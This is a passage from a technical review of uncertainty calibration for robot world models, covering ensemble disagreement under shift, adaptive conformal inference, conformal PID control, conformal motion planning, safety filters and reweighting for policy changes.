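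Feeding the average prediction back to every head also keeps the spread of their predictions small. Suppose one head always predicts 1 cm more movement per step than the average. If it continued from its own predictions, it would be 100 cm ahead after 100 steps. The released code resets it to the average after every step, so it is never more than 1 cm ahead. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

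A separate fault affects the variance that each head predicts. During training, the code draws a random value from the head's predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the true value. On average, that penalty is

(error of the mean)² + (predicted variance)

With an error of 3 and a variance of 4, the training penalty is 13. Lowering the variance to 0 reduces the penalty to 9 without improving the prediction, so training pushes the variance towards zero. In a test on artificial data with known noise, this method underestimated the noise by a factor of 22, while a standard likelihood loss estimated it almost exactly. Li and colleagues had taken the low variance as a sign that the robot's environment contained little randomness. The reward penalty ignores this variance, so the fault doesn't explain the 4.6%, but the fault does leave RWM-U without a usable estimate of aleatoric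 uncertainty.

Singh also multiplied the spread by a different factor for each forecast length, using nine recordings to choose the factors and the tenth to test them. This brought one-sigma coverage close to 68% at every length. Large errors were still too common. A range of two spreads on either side of the forecast should contain 95% of true values, but at 100 steps it contained 84%.

The rescaling was less reliable on recordings that a model had never seen. With Singh's rebuilt models, average coverage at 100 steps was 67%, but only 72 of 180 separate checks met the standard for good calibration. Some ranges were too wide and others too narrow, and these errors offset each other in the average. The released model's training data was not documented, so it may have included the recordings used to test the model.

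All the recordings come from one robot with one gait on flat ground, so they show poor calibration before any shift. Singh also did not train a policy. The released code generates imagined runs for policy training differently, with one head driving each imagined robot, so the penalty's accuracy in those runs is unknown.

Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained policies in a simulator, using their own version of RWM-U. Without a penalty on uncertainty, the policies went into more uncertain states and earned high imagined rewards that didn't carry over to the simulator. A larger penalty weight λ narrowed the gap between imagined and simulator rewards but lowered the imagined reward. A penalty can therefore help even if its scale is wrong, as long as someone can test several values of λ.

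Zymla and colleagues also ran the released RWM-U model on their own recordings of simulated ANYmal D robots. It did no better than always predicting the average reading, although the robot was the same type. They measured only the model's errors, so we don't know whether its disagreement rose enough to give a warning.

### Does calibration change decisions?

A robot can't weigh reward against risk using only a ranking of routes by disagreement. Suppose one route has a predicted reward of 10 and a disagreement of 1, and another has a reward of 12 and a disagreement of 3. With λ = 0.5, the penalised rewards are 9.5 and 10.5, so the robot takes the second route. With λ = 2, they are 8 and 6, so it takes the first, even though the order of the disagreements is the same.

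Engineers can find a good λ by trying different values, as in the tests with ANYmal D, but that λ stays good only while the relationship between disagreement and error stays the same. That relationship also differs between tasks, so *UNIQ* (2026) uses conformal prediction to put disagreement on a common scale before an agent acts on it.

An alternative is to recalibrate the world model itself, as Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) did in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using data held out from training. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that the robot will stop within 65 cm, but on held-out trials the robot stops within the model's 90% limits only 70% of the time. Recalibration relabels 65 cm as the 70% limit and moves the 90% limit further out. The agent repeats the procedure each time it collects new data.

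In theory, calibration helps because planning relies on average rewards. An overconfident model gives too little weight to rare, low-reward outcomes, so its averages are too high. Malik and colleagues prove that a calibrated model correctly predicts a policy's average reward when the calibration data match the situations the policy encounters.

On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, a PETS-style planner with recalibration came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 steps, half as many as the previous leading method needed. On two other control tasks, it did at least as well as the same planner without recalibration.

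A second test used sales records from a supermarket chain in Ecuador. The agent ordered perishable goods and lost a point for every item that spoiled and every item a customer wanted but couldn't buy.

| | Original model | Recalibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Spoiled items | 3,148 | 7,466 |
| Unmet demand | 17,358 | 9,327 |
| Total loss | 20,506 | 16,793 |

With the original model, the agent ordered too little. Recalibration more than doubled spoilage but cut total loss by 18%, because far fewer items ran out.

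A third test suggests that recalibration helps when a model's assumptions are wrong. Malik and colleagues applied it to a UCB rule that assumes a linear relationship between rewards and what the agent observes. Recalibration made no difference on artificial data where this assumption was true, but it raised the total reward from 208 to 604, out of a possible 1,200, on census data where the assumption was false.

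Still, Malik and colleagues acknowledge that an uncalibrated model may work just as well if it ranks the agent's actions correctly. Later tests show less benefit. *HopCast* (2025) introduced a calibrated world model for long forecasts, but it performed only about as well as ordinary ensembles in PETS-style planning. *Calibration-Risk Routing for Controlled World-Model Adaptation* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) used calibration to choose between correcting an old simulator and fitting a new model after a shift. The agent reserves some of the new data to measure each option's calibration, and uses the better-calibrated one. Across 540 runs with three simulated shifts, it earned more reward than DARC, an earlier adaptation method, in every environment. But the runs didn't settle whether it earned more than an agent that just learned a model from the new data.

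In some uses, an agent needs only a threshold. Zymla and colleagues used disagreement to decide how far ahead a world model should predict during training, stopping each forecast once disagreement passed a fixed level. This matched the standard method's accuracy with 72% fewer forecast steps. They set that level from the model's disagreement early in training, so it didn't have to match any physical error. Replaying the same sequence of forecast lengths later without checking disagreement gave equally accurate results, so the model didn't need disagreement once it had helped find a good schedule.

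### When the inputs change

Much of the confidence in ensembles under shift comes from tests on image classifiers. An influential 2019 paper by Ovadia and colleagues, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured whether networks stayed calibrated as their input images became more corrupted. Ensembles did comparatively well, although their estimates still got worse as the corruption grew. A later benchmark tested models on new cities, seasons or kinds of text. Khan and Šiljak (2026) point out in *Nothing to Disagree About* that both benchmarks change a model's inputs but not the rule that connects those inputs to outcomes.

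Generalist robot policies often face this kind of shift because people give them new tasks and unfamiliar objects. The spread of a policy's possible movements is again a poor predictor of failure, since a robot may be able to grasp a cup equally well from the left or the right.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by comparing how several copies of a policy produce their movements. These policies use flow matching, which starts from random numbers and shifts them in small steps until they form a movement. At each step, the network calculates a velocity, the direction and speed of the next shift. The researchers give the copies the same half-finished movement and measure the squared difference between their velocities. They weight this difference by s / (1 − s), where s runs from 0 at the start to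 1 at the end, so differences count nine times as much at s = 0.9 as at s = 0.5. Two copies that both allow a left or a right grasp will calculate similar velocities, so a large difference indicates that the copies have learned different things about the task.

This measure detected failures 8 percentage points more accurately than existing methods. The researchers also used it to decide which tasks and starting positions human experts should demonstrate. This raised the average success rate on three real tasks from 39% to 47% with the same number of demonstrations. Choosing demonstrations requires only a good ranking, so this gain doesn't show that the measure has the right scale. Römer and colleagues also warn that an unfamiliar image isn't by itself a reliable sign of failure, since a policy may perform well in a scene that looks new.

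### When the floor becomes slippery

A worn hospital floor may look the same as before. Khan and Šiljak tested what happens to disagreement between models when the physics changes but the appearance doesn't. They used DINO-WM, a world model for planning from camera images, on a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. A pretrained vision network with fixed parameters turns each image into a list of features. A second network predicts the next features from the last three images and the pusher's motion and actions. Khan and Šiljak trained three copies of the second network and measured the disagreement between their predictions.

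The experimenters ran 200 pairs of simulations, keeping both runs in a pair identical until they changed the conditions in one. The table shows the factor by which this change multiplied each measure. "Physical error" is the distance between the block's predicted and actual final positions. "Surprise" is the difference between the predicted and actual features of the next camera image. A robot can measure surprise for itself.

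| Change | Physical error | Surprise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove, at the step when it happened | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the errors nearly tripled while disagreement fell by almost a quarter. Two steps after the shove, when the displaced block was visible in the images, disagreement had dropped to 0.74 times its normal level. It rose most, to 1.13 times its normal level, when only the lighting changed. An alarm set to go off in 5% of unchanged runs went off in 2% of the runs on the slippery floor, so a robot relying on it would have been least cautious when its model's errors were largest.

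The networks failed to disagree because none of them used the block's motion. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier images with copies of the current one, which removed all signs of motion, prediction errors changed by at most a few percent. The fully trained DINO-WM that its developers released behaved the same way. The information was available in the features, since a simple classifier could often use them to tell a slippery floor from a normal one. But on the training floor, the block moved only while the pusher touched it, so the networks could predict well without learning how it slides.

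A more varied ensemble probably wouldn't solve this, because evidence that none of the networks use can't make them disagree. Training on floors with different friction would probably help with slippery floors, but the networks could still fail to use evidence about whatever else stayed constant in training. GRAM's uncertainty signal did rise when its robot carried an unfamiliar load. GRAM's network takes in the robot's recent movements and actions, which show how the body has responded, so the type of input may matter more than the number of models.

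Disagreement was more useful before the shift. Its rank correlation with physical error was 0.56 one step ahead but fell to 0.22 by 15 steps. Singh's figure of 0.90 is much higher partly because it combines forecasts of different lengths, and both error and disagreement grow with length. Khan and Šiljak calculated theirs only among forecasts of the same length. When they did combine lengths, the number of steps ranked errors as well as disagreement did, whereas Singh found that disagreement ranked them better.

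The experiment is limited to one simulated task, and its three networks had only about 5% as many training steps as the released model. Better-trained networks might set off the alarm at different rates, but training alone is unlikely to fix the problem, because even the released model neglects motion. Khan and Šiljak also describe related results by Berger and colleagues, who studied a different kind of world model. In long forecasts, those models drifted towards familiar situations, where the members agreed with each other even as their predictions moved further from reality.

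Surprise, unlike disagreement, more than doubled on the slippery floor. The robot can measure surprise only after it acts, which is too late to predict the first slide. But it can use the error to widen its safety margin before the next corner, as Huang and colleagues' simulated car did.

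## Can error bounds be kept valid while the environment changes?

A robot that widens its safety margin after a surprise needs a rule for how far to widen it and when to narrow it again. Split conformal prediction sets the margin once, from past errors, so the margin stays the same when the floor wears and the errors grow. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed a rule that adjusts the margin after every outcome.

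### One miss for every nine hits

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) keeps a running error allowance, which determines how many past errors the margin has to cover. At an allowance of 10%, the margin covers 90% of past errors, and at 5% it covers 95%. After each stop, the robot checks whether the true stopping distance fell inside the predicted range, and updates the allowance:

new allowance = old allowance + γ(α − miss)

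Here α is the target error rate, γ is the step size, and "miss" is 1 if the robot's range missed and 0 if it hit. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.05, a miss changes the allowance by 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.045, and a hit changes it by 0.05 × (0.1 − 0) = +0.005. One miss cancels nine hits, so the allowance stays level only if the range misses one time in ten.

| Event | Allowance afterwards | Past errors the margin covers |
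|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 90% |
| Miss | 0.055 | 94.5% |
| Second miss | 0.010 | 99% |
| Third miss | −0.035 | Infinite range |
| Eight hits in a row | 0.005 | 99.5% |

When the allowance falls below zero, the range becomes infinite. An infinite range is no use for planning a stop, but it always contains the true value, and the coverage guarantee depends on this.

### A guarantee from arithmetic

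Adding up the updates over T stops gives

final allowance = initial allowance + γ(αT − number of misses)

which rearranges to

miss rate − α = (initial allowance − final allowance) / (γT)

The allowance always stays between −γ and 1 + γ because no update is larger than γ and the allowance moves back whenever it leaves the interval from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the range becomes infinite, so the next outcome is a hit and the allowance rises. If it goes above 1, the range is empty, so the next outcome is a miss and the allowance falls. The right-hand side therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. With an initial allowance of 0.1 and a step of 0.05, the miss rate differs from 10% by at most 0.95 / (0.05T), or 19/T. After 1,000 stops, the miss rate must be between 8.1% and 11.9%.

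This argument doesn't depend on the floor, the world model or any probability, so it holds even if the floor changes every day or an adversary picks the errors. The robot only has to find out after each stop whether its range was right.

For the same reason, ranges can meet the guarantee without being useful. A program that ignored the robot and issued nine infinite ranges followed by an empty one would have exactly 90% coverage.

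### When misses cluster

The guarantee holds only on average over time, so misses can cluster just after a change. Suppose the robot has worked for weeks on a newly resurfaced floor, where its errors are smaller than the recorded ones, and the allowance has risen to 0.5. If someone then spills oil, the robot can miss 12 times in a row before the range becomes infinite, or 112 times with a step of 0.005.

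A larger step reacts faster but makes the ranges unstable. With a step of 0.2, a single miss takes the allowance from 0.1 to −0.08, and the range stays infinite until the robot has recorded several hits. Gibbs and Candès show that, in a simplified model, the best step grows with the square root of how far the ideal allowance moves between outcomes, so if the environment changes four times as fast, the step should double. Choosing the step, like choosing a learning rate, therefore requires knowing how volatile the environment is.

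A follow-up method, DtACI, avoids having to choose one step size by running several at once and giving more weight to those that have recently done well. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) proves limits on DtACI's errors over short periods, without assuming that the size of the shift is known or constant.

Gibbs and Candès tested plain ACI with a step of 0.005 on two tasks. The first was to predict how much share prices would fluctuate each day. With a fixed allowance, the predicted ranges often missed the true value for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while ACI's coverage stayed close to 90%. However, they measured coverage over windows of about two years, which could hide a month of poor coverage. The second task was to predict county vote totals in the 2020 US presidential election, with about 3,000 counties reporting from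 east to west. With a fixed allowance, coverage fell whenever the count reached a new time zone, while ACI held it at about 90% in windows of 300 counties.

Coverage also depends on how errors are measured. In the share-price test, Gibbs and Candès divided each error by the forecast, which kept the typical error fairly stable as markets became calmer or more volatile. When they used raw errors instead, ACI's coverage swung much further from 90%. The delivery robot could similarly record a 6 cm error on a predicted 60 cm stopping distance as 10%.

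Planning ahead also delays the correction. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) describes how a range predicted h steps ahead can be checked only h steps later. If the robot predicts a trolley's position ten steps ahead at every step, it issues ten more ranges before it learns whether the first was right.

### Forecasting the next error

ACI widens a range only after a miss. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) adds a forecast of the errors. Its three-part method borrows from PID control, a standard way to keep a machine at a set level, as cruise control does with a car's speed.

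1. Quantile tracking adjusts the margin directly. With a step of 1 cm and a 10% target, a miss widens the margin by 0.9 cm and a hit narrows it by 0.1 cm. Unlike ACI, this part never produces an infinite range after a run of misses.
2. Error integration adds up all past misses and hits, and corrects the margin more strongly the further their total is from the target.
3. A "scorecaster", a second forecasting model, predicts how large a margin the next case will need.

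Suppose a floor is slippery every Monday after waxing. The first two parts widen the margin after Monday's first misses, but a scorecaster that has learned the pattern can widen it beforehand. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that long-run coverage holds for any scorecaster, because the integration part eventually overrides a bad one. A poor forecast can still make the ranges wider or less stable.

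They tested the method on official four-week forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, with a coverage target of 80%.

| | Official forecast | With conformal PID |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage in ten weeks of the 2020–21 winter wave | 20% | 70% |
| Coverage overall | 82% | 86% |
| Longest run of misses | 6 | 2 |
| Average width of the range, in deaths | 625 | 858 |

The official forecast met its target on average but missed eight times in ten weeks when deaths were surging. The scorecaster helped because it used data from all 50 states. Most of the models behind the official forecast treated each state separately, so the scorecaster could learn from their errors in other states and correct the forecast for California. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from anticipation, because the ranges also became 37% wider on average and the comparison doesn't include a version without the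 scorecaster.

In a test on electricity demand in New South Wales, ACI and conformal PID both covered about 90% of outcomes, but the median width of the ranges was 0.426 for ACI and 0.175 for conformal PID, on a scale where demand runs from 0 to 1. At least a tenth of ACI's ranges were infinite. The underlying forecaster was retrained only once a day, and its errors followed a daily pattern that the scorecaster could learn. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that gains this large are likely only when the original forecaster is flawed.

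When the errors have no pattern, the scorecaster adds noise. With Amazon's share price, it made both coverage and width more variable. Prognosticator has the same problem when it fits a trend to an unchanging environment.

Tuning affects the width of the ranges even when average coverage looks fine. In *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran 343 differently tuned PID controllers on the same simulated forecasts. All of them covered between 90.1% and 90.9% of outcomes, but with ranges of different widths. A weighted combination of the controllers had an average width of 0.352, against 0.360 for a standard controller chosen in advance. The best controller in hindsight reached 0.348, so a robot has little to gain here from perfect tuning. Tuning may matter more after a sudden change, when a fast controller may swing between ranges that are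 too wide and too narrow, and a slow one may keep missing outcomes.

### Planning around a moving range

A planner can treat the error margin as part of the obstacle. If a robot predicts where a trolley will be in two seconds, with an error margin of 40 cm, it plans a path that stays at least 40 cm from that spot at that time. When the margin grows, the robot takes a wider path or waits.

*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents two planners based on this idea. The first plans a long route in advance. For each place and time, it calculates the share of recorded prediction errors that are smaller than the distance to the nearest predicted obstacle. If a spot is 50 cm from the trolley's predicted position and 92 of 100 recorded errors were below 50 cm, the spot counts as 92% safe. The planner then looks for a fast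 route through places and times that are safe enough.

A collision is more likely over a whole route than at any single point on it. Liang and colleagues bound the chance of a collision on the route by adding up the risks at each moment the planner checks. With 20 checks at 99% confidence each, the chance of completing the route without a collision is at least 80%. At 95% confidence, the risks add up to 100%, so the bound gives no guarantee.

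While the robot moves, the second planner uses a statistical test to compare recent prediction errors with the recorded ones. If they differ, it stops using the recorded errors and multiplies a safety scale by exp(κ(miss − α)) after each outcome. With κ = 0.1 and a target miss rate of α = 10%, a miss raises the scale by about 9% and a hit lowers it by about 1%. The planner requires high confidence for the next moment and less for later ones, because the ranges around distant predictions could otherwise block every path. It carries out only the first part of each plan before planning again.

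This scale has an upper limit, so the planner can't ensure a hit by making the range infinite. Its guarantee therefore assumes that some scale within the limits would give the right miss rate, which ACI's guarantee doesn't need to assume.

The evidence for both planners is a few illustrated runs. In one, a planner without adaptive ranges collided with an obstacle between time steps 9 and 12, while the adaptive planner avoided the obstacles. Liang and colleagues report no collision or success rates over many runs, so we can't tell how often the adaptive ranges change the outcome.

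### Changing the shape as well as the size

A shift can also change the direction of errors. Suppose a worn tyre makes the robot end up 20 cm to the left of each predicted position, give or take 5 cm. A circle centred on the predicted position needs a radius of 25 cm to contain these errors, while one centred 20 cm to the left needs only 5 cm and has 1/25 of the area. The larger circle might rule out a corridor that the robot could safely use.

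*AdaptNC* (Tumu, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) adjusts both the size and shape of the error bound. DtACI sets the size at every step. Every 20 or 100 steps, depending on the task, the system also redraws the shape by estimating where the densest 90% of errors lie and outlining them. The estimate gives more weight to recent errors when the environment seems to be changing quickly.

A new shape makes the old size setting unreliable, a problem Tumu and colleagues call "coverage shock". The system therefore replays recent observations as if the new shape had been in use all along and uses the resulting size setting.

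AdaptNC was tested on three simulated tasks with a 90% coverage target. A robot located itself from wireless signals whose behaviour changed, a predictor tracked eight agents that gradually began to react to others further away, and another tracked a drone whose motors slowly degraded. The table shows coverage and the average area of the range over 50 runs of 6,000 steps.

| Method | Wireless location | Moving agents | Drone |
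|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptNC | 90.6%, area 27.8 | 91.6%, area 43.6 | 92.5%, area 0.04 |
| AdaptNC without replay | 94.8%, area 38.6 | 87.9%, area 73.5 | 80.1%, area 0.07 |
| DtACI (size only) | 92.2%, area 43.1 | 80.0%, area 52.7 | 87.4%, area 0.44 |
| Split conformal (fixed) | 97.1%, area 98.9 | 3.0%, area 0.71 | 60.1%, area 0.21 |

AdaptNC came closest to 90% coverage in all three tasks, though only narrowly for the drone. Its ranges were always smaller than DtACI's, with about a tenth of the area for the drone. Without replay, coverage for the drone fell to 80%. The fixed ranges, which relied on an old calibration, were far too wide in one task and contained only 3% of outcomes in another.

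DtACI's 80% coverage of the moving agents doesn't contradict the long-run guarantee, because DtACI's guarantee, unlike plain ACI's, requires the shift to fade over time, and here it kept growing. With immediate feedback and a step of 0.05, plain ACI's coverage would have had to end up within about 0.3 percentage points of 90% after 6,000 steps, though perhaps by issuing many infinite ranges. Tumu and colleagues didn't include plain ACI.

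The experiments also didn't have a robot plan with the ranges. Smaller areas should leave a robot more room to move, but they didn't measure collisions or completed tasks.

### Becoming more pessimistic when the world model is wrong

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested adaptive ranges in a system that acts on them. The system builds on a safety filter, a program that monitors a robot's policy and hands control to a cautious backup policy when danger is near. The filter uses a world model to predict the robot's next latent state, a compressed description of what the cameras will show. A learned safety value then estimates how close the robot will come to failure from that state, even if it acts as safely as possible. If the world model's predictions are too optimistic, the safety value is too high and the backup policy takes over too late.

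Cao and Bansal measure the distance between each predicted latent state and the one inferred from the next camera image. ACI turns these errors into a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value it can find within that radius. Suppose the predicted state has a safety value of 0.4, and the backup policy takes over at 0.15 or below. While the errors are small, the lowest value within the radius might be 0.35, so the robot carries on. After a few bad predictions, the radius grows to include a state with a value of 0.1, so the backup policy takes over.

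Cao and Bansal compared their filter with three others. LatentSafe relies on the predicted safety value, UNISafe treats a state as unsafe when an ensemble disagrees about it, and ACoFi checks whether the safety values are consistent with one another. In a simple driving simulation, a slippery patch made the car move 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's disagreement hardly changed on the patch, as Khan and Šiljak found with their slippery floor. ACoFi's signal stayed at zero for several steps because its safety values were wrong but consistent with one another. In the illustrated run, the prediction error rose sharply on the patch and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away in time, while the cars using the other filters crashed.

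In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under ordinary conditions, the adaptive filter had the fewest failures and succeeded about as often as the others. Cao and Bansal then gave the world model delayed images or the wrong time step. With these changes, UNISafe failed least often but frequently stalled the arm before it finished the task. The adaptive filter completed the task most often and failed much less than LatentSafe and ACoFi, although it left more tasks unfinished than under ordinary conditions. Whether it is a better choice than UNISafe depends on how much worse it is to break the vase than to leave the task unfinished.

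Cao and Bansal also tested the filters on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful movements under each of three conditions with each of the four filters, 480 runs in all. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the adaptive filter and UNISafe prevented many failures, while the other two prevented few. When the camera images were ten steps old (about two thirds of a second), the adaptive filter rescued twice as many failed movements as the best of the others. UNISafe could not stall as it did in simulation, because the movements were replayed.

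Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and without formal safety guarantees. They cap the radius because states far from the prediction may be physically impossible, but ACI's proof requires allowing an infinite radius. They instead prove a weaker result, which assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. With the settings for the real arm, it guarantees only that, in at least 75% of runs, the error exceeds the radius on at most 45% of steps, plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. Because this bound is loose and covers prediction errors rather than dropped tomatoes, the evidence for safety comes from the experiments.

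### Preparing for a set of shifts

Long-run coverage is not enough to prevent collisions, because a single error outside the bounds can cause one if it happens at the wrong moment. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) aim for a guarantee that covers every moment of a trip. Their planner is designed in advance for a range of conditions and identifies which one it is in.

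The method requires the robot to measure something that indicates how the environment has shifted, such as traffic density. A diffusion model learns what prediction errors look like at different densities. When the robot measures the current density, the model generates several hundred artificial errors for that density, and conformal prediction uses them to compute a margin. The robot doesn't have to collect errors in the new conditions first.

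The artificial errors may differ from the real ones, so the planner widens its margin using a technique called robust conformal prediction. Suppose up to 3% of real errors could differ from the artificial ones by any amount, and the rest by at most 2 cm. To cover 90% of real errors, the planner takes the margin that covers about 93% of the artificial ones and adds 2 cm. If those limits are right and the planner can always find a path that respects the margins, the whole trip has at least a 90% chance of being collision-free.

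Rahaman and colleagues tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. In all ten test environments, the obstacles moved slightly faster than in the original calibration data, and their destinations differed between environments. The diffusion model trained on five of these environments. The planner identified the current environment from how fast the obstacles moved sideways.

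When the robot planned its whole route at the start, old calibration data led to frequent collisions, and artificial errors without the extra margin still led to some. With the extra margin, the robot was almost always safe, and coverage met the 90% target in all ten environments. When the robot replanned at every step, collisions became rarer even with poor margins, because it could correct its path as the obstacles came closer. A low collision rate therefore doesn't show that a robot's ranges are accurate.

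Preparing in advance takes computing time. Planning alone took about 42 milliseconds per step, and planning plus generating 500 to 1,000 artificial errors took less than half a second. But the simulated robot acts every eighth of a second, so a real robot might need faster hardware or fewer artificial errors. Cao and Bansal's filter took 40 milliseconds, about twice as long as competing methods, which was fast enough for an arm that acts 15 times a second.

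The preparation also works only for shifts that someone anticipated. Four of the five unseen environments lay between ones in the training data, and each run had a single, constant shift. If the delivery robot had prepared for different amounts of traffic, its margin would stay the same after an oil spill that didn't affect traffic. An adaptive range would miss a few times and then widen. A robot could start with a prepared margin and correct it with an adaptive one, but none of these experiments tests that combination.

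Rahaman and colleagues also leave for future work the case where obstacles respond to the robot. In a hospital corridor, people step aside for a fast robot and walk in front of a slow one, so a wider margin could change how people move and therefore the errors it was meant to cover.

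## What happens to calibration when the agent changes its own policy?

When a robot keeps a wider margin around people and this changes how they walk, its error estimates may no longer be accurate. The robot made those estimates from data collected under its old policy and used them to change that policy, so it may now meet situations that the data doesn't describe. All anticipatory adaptation carries this risk, because the agent changes its policy before it has evidence of how the new one performs.

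The remedy depends on what the new policy changes. If the delivery robot starts to brake later in an empty corridor, each kind of stop has the same outcomes as before, and only how often each kind occurs changes. If there are people in the corridor, they may react to the new driving style, which would change the outcomes too.

### Reweighting old errors for a new policy

Suppose the engineers recorded 100 stops in the empty corridor, 90 slow and 10 fast. The errors were below 4 cm on every slow stop and ranged from 4 to 13 cm, in steps of 1 cm, on the fast ones. Split conformal prediction uses the 91st smallest error, 4 cm, as the margin. If a new policy makes half of all stops fast, this margin still covers the slow stops but very few of the fast ones. Coverage drops from 90% to little more than 50%, although neither the floor nor the world model has changed.

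Weighted conformal prediction weights each old error by how much more or less common its situation has become. Fast stops rose from 10% to 50% of the total, so each of their errors counts 5 times, while slow stops fell from 90% to 50%, so each of theirs counts 0.56 times. The margin must now cover 90% of the total weight, including the weight of the new stop, whose unknown error the method treats as infinite. That requires covering nine of the ten fast errors, so the margin grows to 12 cm.

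Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, work out these weights for world models. Each weight has a factor for the state and a factor for the action:

weight = (new frequency of the state / old frequency) × (new probability of the action in that state / old probability)

If the robot visits a wet ward twice as often as before and is five times as likely to brake late there, its old errors from braking late on that ward count ten times as much. The action factor (five) is the ratio that Prognosticator uses to reweight past rewards, and the agent can calculate it in advance from the two policies. The state factor (two) is harder to calculate because it depends on where the new policy takes the robot over many steps.

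Mittal and Gupta estimate the whole weight with a classifier trained to distinguish the old policy's situations from the new one's. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an 80% chance that a situation came from the new policy, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The classifier needs data on which situations and actions occur, but not on their outcomes, so the agent can correct its ranges before it has measured any errors under the new policy.

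Mittal and Gupta prove that inaccurate weights reduce coverage by at most the total variation distance between the true new mix of cases and the mix that the weights imply. This distance is the share of cases that would have to change to turn one mix into the other. If it is 3%, a 90% range still has at least 87% coverage.

They tested the method on 192 one-step transitions from 15 recordings of a real robot arm picking, pushing and folding things. The predictor was a released version of DINO-WM, the image-based world model that Khan and Šiljak studied. Its errors were larger when the arm moved further, so they drew calibration cases mostly from small movements and test cases mostly from large ones. The table shows the coverage of nominal 90% ranges. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted errors that would be about as informative as the 500 weighted ones.

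| Distance between the two mixes | Ordinary ranges | Reweighted ranges | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 25% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 64% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

Reweighting restored coverage even under the strongest shift, but the effective sample size fell from 500 to 73 because a few large movements carried most of the weight. Capping each weight at 5 raised the effective sample size to 125 but lowered coverage to 83.8%.

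The test was easier than a real change of policy, because the shift came from resampling the same 192 transitions and the classifier received the one feature that defined the shift. The guarantee covers only predictions one step ahead. If the old policy never made a fast stop, there are no fast-stop errors to reweight.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

Old data can also show how far a policy may safely change. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe policy and a newly optimised one, and limits how much more likely any action may become than it was under the safe policy.

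Suppose the safe policy takes the pharmacy corner fast 5% of the time, and the optimised policy would do so 60% of the time. If the robot skids on 20% of fast turns and 1% of slow ones, the optimised policy would skid on 12.4% of all turns. If the hospital tolerates skids on 5% of turns, the robot can take about 21% of its turns fast, roughly four times the safe policy's rate. The method estimates such a cap from the safe policy's records. The robot then applies it by proposing actions and rejecting some of them at random.

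Prinster and colleagues choose the cap by starting near the safe policy and raising it for as long as every level so far has passed, with a correction that makes each risk estimate more conservative. Estimating the risk at every level and taking the highest one that looks safe would break the guarantee, because it favours levels whose risk the data happen to understate.

Experiments tested policy control on choosing which data to collect and on designing biological molecules. In the molecule task, a moderate limit on risk could even improve results, because the program wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible designs. The guarantee assumes a stationary environment, so it wouldn't hold if the floor wore out or people changed how they responded to the robot.

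### When a prediction changes its own outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. In the paper's example, a bank expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that result from its own use, so retraining it on those data would not change it.

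Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose heads has a 60% chance when the forecast is 50%, and each extra 10 points in the forecast adds 3 points to that chance. A forecaster who starts at 50% and keeps resetting the forecast to the resulting chance of heads will move to 60%, 63%, then 63.9%, and eventually settle at about 64.3%, where the forecast matches the chance of heads it helps to produce.

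But a stable forecast isn't always the most accurate. In this example, a forecast of 75% has a lower average squared error (0.225 against 0.230), although the true chance is then only 67.5%. The higher forecast moves the coin's true chance further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases where retraining converges on the point with the highest error. Similarly, a delivery robot and the people around it could settle into a pattern where its ranges are accurate but it makes few deliveries.

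### Recalibrating as others react

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, apply this idea to vehicles that avoid one another. Their method, iterative conformal prediction, repeats four steps:

1. The vehicle drives with its current margin and records a new set of trips.
2. It calculates the margin that would have covered the chosen share of errors on those trips.
3. It moves its margin most of the way to the new value.
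4. It stops when the margin barely changes from one round to the next.

The proof of convergence uses the product of two sensitivities: how much everyone's movements change when the margin changes, and how much the calculated margin changes when the movements change. If the product is below 1, each correction is smaller than the last and the margin settles.

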